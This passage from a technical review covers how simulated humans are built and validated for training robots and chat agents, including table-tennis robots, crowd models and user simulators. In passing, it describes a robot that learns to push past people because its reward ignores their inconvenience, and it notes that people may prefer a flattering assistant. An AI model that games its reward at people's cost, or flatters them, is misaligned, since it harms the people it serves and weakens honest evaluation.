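PALM needs a varied population of simulated patients for training, then a few minutes of tracked movement from each new person, but no labels or ratings from them. However, the patient has to put up with the uncorrected robot while it collects this data, and someone who can barely move provides little for it to learn from. Accurate movement predictions also don't show whether the patient is comfortable.

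He and colleagues tested only simulated patients, whose itches were new to the robot but whose behavior came from the same kind of training. They warn that PALM works best with people who resemble its training population, and that it has no safe fallback for anyone who behaves very differently. PALM's fragility in the later RIGID experiments supports this warning.

### A loop between simulation and real people

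Refitting the human model to recordings of people with the robot involves a circular dependency. People respond to what the robot does, so useful recordings require a robot that can already interact with them. Training such a robot in simulation requires the human model that the recordings were meant to provide.

Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022), in *i-Sim2Real*, dealt with this circular problem by starting with a rough model and improving the robot and the model in turn. Their robot arm plays table tennis, and its goal is to keep a rally going with a person for as long as possible. For each player, the loop works as follows:

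1. The player hits balls across the table while the robot does nothing.
2. The researchers reduce these shots to 16 numbers, which are the lowest and highest values of the ball's starting position, its starting velocity and the place where it lands.
3. The robot trains in simulation with balls drawn evenly from these ranges.
4. The robot continues training on the real table for about two hours while the person plays with it.
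5. The researchers add the person's new shots to the data, refit the 16 numbers and return to step 3.

They went through the loop three times. Across the five players, the highest sideways speed in the model was 0.7 to 1.7 meters per second before the robot took part, 2.3 to 3.4 after the first round of play, and 2.7 to 3.5 after the second. Players evidently hit the ball differently when they have to return the robot's shots than when they play across an empty table. Part of the change comes from the method, because a range based on extreme values tends to widen as shots accumulate. For the same reason, the smaller change in the second round is only weak evidence that the players had settled into stable habits.

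### Results at the table

The final policies averaged 22 hits per rally, with a longest rally of 150. The researchers compared them with policies that had trained once in simulation, using the first rough model, and then trained with the person for the same amount of time. Players did not know which policy they were testing.

The loop produced rallies about 70% longer than this simpler method for the two beginners and about 175% longer for the two intermediate players. The simpler method did much better for the one advanced player. Across all five players, the loop's advantage was only about 9% and not statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers excluded the advanced player, but they did so after seeing that this player's results were different.

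Abeyruwan and colleagues suspect that the advanced player's robot learned to hit fast balls with topspin, which the player returned even faster. The human model does not include spin, so the robot could learn to handle it only during the short periods of real play. The model also draws each ball independently, although in a real rally a person's shot depends on the previous one. Four of the five players co-wrote the paper. Each player trained only one robot with each method, so chance could account for some of the differences between players.

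The loop had a clearer benefit when people played with robots trained by someone else. Robots trained with the loop kept about 70% of their performance on average, compared with 30% for robots trained by the simpler method. This was also true of the advanced player's robot.

The researchers also trained new robots from scratch with a human model taken from late in the loop, then gave them only 35% of the usual training time with the person. For beginners and intermediate players, these robots did about as well as those that had gone through the whole loop. The improvement therefore came mainly from the better model, and a developer who had that model at the start could skip most of the training with real people.

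In a test with one person and no training on the real table, a robot trained with very wide hand-picked ranges, including balls at up to 35 meters per second, had rallies about 40% shorter than one trained with the fitted model. A narrower hand-picked set, which largely overlapped with the fitted model, did about as well as it. Variety can therefore replace measurement if someone guesses roughly the right range, but practice with balls that no player hits can make the robot play worse.

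### Where repeated refitting can lead

The loop needs repeated encounters with real people, and in the earliest ones the robot has been trained with the least accurate model of them. In table tennis, training and testing took about 20 hours per player. An early mistake in that game usually ends a rally, but in physical care it could injure someone. A developer would need to limit the robot's speed and force, or use virtual reality for the first rounds.

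Refitting also cannot correct errors in anything the model leaves out, such as spin. Even a perfect fit would describe only how people behave with the current robot. In the doorway example from earlier, pushing is the better choice if more than 85% of people yield. Suppose 60% of people yield to an unfamiliar robot, but 90% do once they know that it pushes. A robot whose initial model assumes that 95% yield will push. People will then learn to make way, the refitted rate will be 90%, and the robot will keep pushing. A robot whose initial model assumes 60% will wait, and it will still wait after refitting if people go on yielding at that rate. Both robots end up with an accurate human model and the best response to it. The pushing robot loses fewer points, 2 per doorway instead of 3, because its reward does not count the inconvenience to the people who step aside.

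## How to validate a human model

Five kinds of test can help a developer decide whether a human model is good enough to train with. The table lists them from weakest to strongest evidence of how the trained agent will treat people.

| Test | What it compares | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance without the agent | Simulated and real people when the agent plays no part | Wrong reactions to the agent |
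| Reaction to the agent | How simulated and real people change when the agent behaves differently | Wrong reactions to agents that nobody tested |
| Equal task difficulty | One agent's success rates with simulated and real people | Errors that cancel out |
| Stability of conclusions | Results from several human models | Errors that all the models share |
| The trained agent with people | Agents that trained with different human models | Harm that the test does not measure |

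An even more basic check is whether the program correctly carries out its author's rules, which it can do even if the rules are bad. *Automated Quality Assessment of Space-Continuous Models for Pedestrian Dynamics* (Kurtc, Chraibi and Tordeux, 2018) calls this check verification and distinguishes it from validation, which compares the resulting behavior with that of real people.

### Crowds without a robot

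Engineers who plan exits and stations rely mainly on two measurements, the fundamental diagram and the flow through bottlenecks. The fundamental diagram shows how people slow down as a crowd gets denser. If ρ is the number of people per square meter, v their average speed and w the width of a corridor, the number who pass a given line each second is

J = ρ × v × w

A widely used curve by Weidmann, who combined 25 sets of measurements, gives the speed in meters per second as

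v = 1.34 × (1 − exp(−1.913 × (1/ρ − 1/5.4)))

With one person per square meter, people walk at 1.06 meters per second, and 2.1 people per second get through a corridor 2 meters wide. With two per square meter, the speed drops to 0.61, but the flow rises to 2.4 because there are more people. With four, the speed drops to 0.16 and the flow falls to about 1.25.

Other published curves look quite different. In *Enhanced empirical data for the fundamental diagram and the flow through bottlenecks*, Seyfried, Boltes and colleagues (2008) found that the maximum flow ranges from 1.2 to 1.8 people per second for each meter of width. The density at which everyone comes to a standstill ranges from 3.8 to 10 people per square meter. Researchers have suggested cultural differences, two-way traffic and people's reasons for walking as explanations, but do not agree on any of them.

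The curve relating walking speed to crowd density also depends on how it is measured. Seyfried and colleagues filmed up to 250 soldiers walking through corridors and openings. For people walking in single file, they calculated the curve in two ways from the same recorded paths. The first method averaged the speeds of everyone who crossed a line within 30 seconds, and the second averaged the speeds of everyone on a 4-meter stretch at one moment. The results differed at high densities, where people repeatedly stop and start. People standing still do not cross the line, so only the second method counts them. If half the people in a queue stand still and half walk at 0.4 meters per second, the first method gives an average speed of 0.4 meters per second and the second gives 0.2. A fair test must therefore measure the simulated crowd the same way as the real one.

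Kurtc and colleagues turned this comparison into a score from 0 to 1. They group the observations into narrow density ranges and compare the distributions of real and simulated walking speeds in each. If 30% of real people and 45% of simulated people walk slower than half a meter per second, the gap at that speed is 0.15. They take the largest gap in each density range, and the score is 1 minus the weighted average of these gaps. Two models of single-file walking scored 0.87 and 0.89. The full method averages the scores from six experiments, including two-way corridors and T-junctions, but the overall score is zero if the program fails any verification test.

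A bottleneck test counts how many people get through a narrow opening each second. Kretz, Hengst and Vortisch (2008), in *Pedestrian Flow at Bottlenecks*, sent groups of 100 simulated pedestrians through openings 40 to 100 centimeters wide, using a version of the social force model. With the standard settings, the results fell within the range found in experiments with people. Most of the settings they tried also reproduced a dip in flow per meter of width that occurs with real people, though at a slightly narrower opening.

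In one of the real experiments, the dip in flow came when the opening was about 70 centimeters wide. Two people arrived together, hesitated because they weren't sure they would both fit, and then negotiated who went first. Simulated pedestrians that only respond to forces cannot do this, so their dip must have another cause. A robot at a narrow opening has to deal with the hesitation, and a model can match the flow curve without reproducing it. Kretz and colleagues warn that a model can even produce the right totals because two unrealistic effects cancel out.

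### The RiMEA tests

RiMEA, a German guideline for evacuation simulators, combines such measurements with simpler checks. Zhou, Klein and Mayer (2015), in *Guideline for Crowd Evacuation Simulation*, applied all 14 tests in version 2.2.1 to their own simulator. The tests include the following:

- One person with a set speed must walk along a 40-meter corridor in 26 to 34 seconds.
- Twenty people must turn a corner without walking through a wall.
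- People on a ring-shaped path must slow down in line with Weidmann's curve as the path fills up.
- A room with 1,000 people must take roughly twice as long to empty when two of its four exits are closed.
- When the nearest exit is overcrowded, at least 20% of people must use another one.
- People leaving a room through a narrow corridor must form a crowd in front of the corridor but not beyond it.

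The simulator passed every test, although its pedestrians are very simple. The floor is a grid of hexagonal cells. At each step, a person stays put or moves to a free neighboring cell, chosen by a formula that draws people toward their destination and away from each other.

Models can give very different results on the same test. Seer and Matyus ran the narrow-corridor test with three models in *A Comparison of Microscopic Pedestrian Simulation Models based on RiMEA Test Cases* (2015). The average walking time was 161 seconds with a cell-based model, 185 with social forces and 395 with ORCA. As Zhou, Klein and Mayer describe it, the test checks only where the crowd forms, so a model could pass with any of these times.

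For a long time, researchers did not agree on which tests to use. In *Empirical results for pedestrian dynamics and their implications for cellular automata models*, Schadschneider and Seyfried (2010) complained that people tended to prefer methods that favored their own models. The US standards agency NIST (2013) found no international standard for testing building evacuation models, but the standards body ISO (2020) has since published one.

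None of the RiMEA tests described by Zhou, Klein and Mayer includes a robot, so greater accuracy on them can't show how simulated people respond to one. Two copies of a crowd that passes all 14 tests could differ only in that people in the first step out of the way of any robot within 3 meters, while people in the second don't notice robots. With no robot present, both copies would have the same fundamental diagram, bottleneck flow and RiMEA results. Yet a robot trained in the first crowd would probably collide often in the second, as in the experiments with visible and invisible robots. A test of how fast a building empties doesn't need to include a robot, but passing such tests is weak evidence that a crowd is suitable for training one.

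Chat users always write to an assistant, so their behavior can't be recorded without one, the way a crowd can be recorded without a robot. The closest test keeps the earlier messages fixed and examines only the user's next message. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), 360 people saw a user's history and two possible replies, and guessed which one the user had written. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) instead sorts behavior into clusters and compares how common each cluster is among real and simulated users. This can reveal that simulated users all behave alike, even when each message is believable.

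### Changing the agent's behavior

To test reactivity, researchers have to change what the agent does and check whether simulated people respond as real ones do. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) paid 897 people to look for clothes with a chat assistant as if shopping for themselves. In about a fifth of the tasks, the assistant was designed to misinterpret keywords, dwell on trivia and search the catalog using incomplete information. After each task, participants rated every turn.

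A simulator that has learned from conversations with one assistant should change its behavior as people do when it is paired with another. Meshi and colleagues call testing this counterfactual validation. In their study, people's reported frustration was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, while their satisfaction was 0.38 and 0.23. All three simulators differed clearly from people. However, the two that drew on human conversations, one through examples in its prompt and the other through fine-tuning, adapted more realistically than the one that had only instructions, even though those instructions included quitting if it became too annoyed.

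The choice of judge can distort such a test. When a language model rated the human conversations, it exaggerated the difference between the good and bad assistants. So comparing its ratings of simulated users with people's ratings of their own experience could make a realistic simulator appear to overreact.

To validate a human model used to train robots, developers could run one robot that yields early and another that yields late, both with real people and in the simulator. They could then check whether switching robots changes simulated people's paths as much as it changes real people's. A close match would validate the model only for those two robots, and training may produce one that behaves like neither.

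Paid participants may also react differently from people with something at stake. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) therefore compares simulated customers with real purchase outcomes and notes that earlier studies measured simulators against role-players.

### Equal difficulty and stable conclusions

A simulator may react believably but still make an agent's tasks too easy. The calibration error detects this by comparing how often the agent succeeds with simulated people and with real people. Li and colleagues describe a related test, SimulatorArena, which checks whether ratings based on simulated users agree with human ratings.

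Even if an agent succeeds as often with simulated customers as with real ones, the simulator may be unsuitable for training. Suppose a simulated customer volunteers every detail, which helps the agent, but also gives the wrong order number too often, which hurts it. These two errors could cancel out in the success rate, but an agent trained with this customer would still get too little practice asking questions and too much checking order numbers.

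When developers have several plausible human models, they can check whether a conclusion holds with all of them. In the doorway example, a robot should push only if more than 85% of people yield. Models with yielding rates of 60% and 95% lead to opposite habits, so the real rate is worth measuring. Models with rates of 88%, 92% and 96% all lead to pushing, but all three are wrong if only 60% of real people yield. Agreement is more convincing when the models differ in ways that could change the conclusion, for instance if they include patients like those RIGID finds by searching for movements that make a robot fail.

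Failed runs can make conclusions look less stable than they are. When Tan and colleagues switched between simulated populations, 25.8% of the rankings by average pedestrian delay reversed, as did 8.7% of the rankings by the robot's travel time. Among encounters that every robot completed, these figures fell to 21.5% and 5.0%. The failures explain some of the reversals, but rankings by pedestrian delay still depended much more on the population than rankings by travel time did.

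Zhou and colleagues regard agreement between simulators as a reason for more confidence, but not as a substitute for testing with people. The virtual reality study of care robots supports this view, because its original and revised policies earned similar scores with simulated patients but not with people.

### When resemblance and usefulness seem to conflict

The most direct test of a human model is to train an agent with it and then see how the agent does with people. The results can seem to contradict tests of how closely the model resembles people. On the User-Sim Index, UserLM-8B, which was fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, scored 62.0, while the best role-playing simulator scored 76.0. Yet people preferred the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with a simulator fine-tuned in much the same way.

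The difference in tasks probably explains part of this. UserLM-8B was trained on open-ended chats, but Zhou and colleagues tested it in the role of a τ-bench customer, who has to follow detailed instructions. Suh and colleagues tested their assistants on open-ended tasks and leave settings like τ-bench to future work.

Zhou and colleagues favor weak instruction-following as the explanation, which would fit some of UserLM-8B's mistakes. The model sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. It also gave 4.8 order numbers or similar identifiers per turn, compared with 2.6 for people, and used words expressing certainty in 10.6% of turns, compared with 1.0% for people.

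The component scores support this explanation. UserLM-8B's index was 9.2 points below GPT-4o's, and 8.6 of those points come from how it gave information and clarified things, both of which depend heavily on the instruction. Its reactions to errors were closer to people's than GPT-4o's were. But its style score was no better than GPT-4o's, even though it had learned from real messages. Poor instruction-following does not explain that result, which may have occurred because people write to a shop differently from how they write to a chatbot.

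A simulator may also be useful without closely resembling people. An unrealistically polite one, for example, can still rank an assistant's replies correctly. Meshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bernard and Balog, which found that making a simulator more like people does not necessarily make it better at predicting a system's performance. Similarly, the robots that practiced with randomly moving pedestrians improved even though those pedestrians were unrealistic.

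In the experiments by Suh and colleagues, though, larger fine-tuned simulators both predicted real users' messages more accurately and trained better assistants, so the apparent conflict is only weak evidence that resemblance is unimportant. A more likely explanation is that a simulator can resemble users in one kind of conversation but not in another. A decisive experiment would train customer-service agents with UserLM-8B and with a role-playing simulator, then test both agents with people.

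### Judging a human model by the agent it trains

Suh and colleagues argue that developers should judge a simulator by its downstream utility, meaning how well an assistant trained with it does with real people. This standard weighs each error by its effect on the assistant's performance. In the doorway example, the model with the larger error taught the right habit, and measuring how closely each model resembled people would not have shown this. The standard can also expose errors that nobody thought to look for, such as the fixed torso heights of the simulated patients in Assistive Gym.

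*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* uses "downstream utility" differently, to mean how well simulated users expose the weaknesses of a fixed customer-service agent. This measure helps find faults, but it does not show what an agent would learn from those users.

Validating a simulator this way is expensive because developers have to train an assistant with each simulator and then recruit people to compare the results. As a cheaper substitute, Suh and colleagues suggest testing each assistant with simulators it did not train with. In their study, this substitute produced the same winner as the human comparison but overstated the benefit of training with the simple role-player.

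A result with people also applies only to the combination of agent, reward and training method tested. When Naous and colleagues used different judges and smaller simulators, the choice of simulator mattered much less. A poor result may come from inadequate training rather than the human model, as it evidently did for the robot trained with social-force pedestrians in the walking-tour experiments.

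A validation result can also go out of date, because the simulator must stay realistic as further training changes the agent. Suh and colleagues mention several remedies, including short simulated exchanges that branch off from real conversations, which give errors less time to build up. Developers could also retrain the simulator repeatedly or build one that estimates its own uncertainty.

A test with people can also reward the wrong behavior. People may prefer an assistant that flatters them, and may learn to make way for a robot that pushes. In physical care, a bad policy could injure the people who test it. Developers therefore still need tests without live participants to catch dangerous policies early and to find out why a human model produced a good or bad agent.

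### Planning a check with people

Suppose a customer-service agent succeeds with 78% of simulated customers, and its developer wants to know whether it does much worse with people. A drop to 64% is a realistic difference to test for, because it is close to the gap Zhou and colleagues found with the most favorable simulator.

The developer should first divide the people whose conversations were collected into two groups, one for fitting the simulator and one for testing it. If only the conversations are divided, the same person's habits could appear in both sets. The rules used to score the simulator in testing should also differ from those used to train it. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* evaluates its simulator partly with rules that had served as rewards in training, so high scores on those rules may show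 only that the simulator learned to satisfy them.

Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of the simulated tasks that covers each area of use and includes both easy and hard tasks. For two areas, the developer could choose 40 tasks, with five at each of four difficulty levels in each area. The developer can define the levels by the average success rate across several simulators, so that no single simulator determines what counts as hard.

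The number of conversations needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, which statisticians call 80% power. For 78% and 64%, the formula gives

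n = 7.84 × (0.1716 + 0.2304) / 0.0196 ≈ 161

The developer therefore needs about 160 conversations with simulated customers and 160 with people, or four people for each of the 40 tasks. If the developer can run many thousands of simulated conversations, the term 0.1716 practically disappears and about 92 conversations with people are enough. Smaller differences take many more conversations to detect. Distinguishing 71% from 64% would take about 700 per group.

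The formula assumes independent conversations, so it is best for each person to take part only once. If 40 people have four conversations each, a patient person may help the agent in all four. With a correlation of 0.1 between one person's conversations, the required number of conversations grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, to about 210.

Even if the check finds no significant difference, the simulator may still be wrong. The margin of error for the difference is about 10 percentage points with 160 conversations per group, and about 20 at a single difficulty level, with 40 per group. Conclusions about a particular group, such as older customers or speakers of one dialect, need a large enough sample from that group.

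This check shows whether the simulator predicts the agent's success rate. To find out whether training with the simulator helped, the developer also has to have people test the agent as it was before that training. If the expected rates were again 64% and 78%, each version would need about 160 people, assigned at random and not told which version they have. The developer should also decide in advance which conversations to exclude, and report the results with and without them, because exclusions can change whether a difference is significant, as they did in the Overcooked study.

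The published results should describe the people in enough detail for readers to judge who else the results might apply to. This includes:

- how many people took part, how the developer recruited and paid them, and how many the developer excluded
- their ages, countries, languages and dialects, and any disabilities that affect the task
- their experience with similar agents
- whether they had a real need or played a role

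Zhou and colleagues recruited adults aged 18 to 80 through a website for paid studies. The average age was 39, and 44% of participants were female and 34% were not White. The researchers describe the participants as a mostly English-speaking US population playing a role, and caution that other users may behave differently.

For robots, researchers should also report the place and the task with their results. Francis and colleagues suggest that a delivery robot should keep farther from people than a guide robot, and that politeness matters less when a hospital robot is bringing a doctor an emergency drug. A check with hotel guests would therefore be weak evidence of how the same robot should behave in a hospital.
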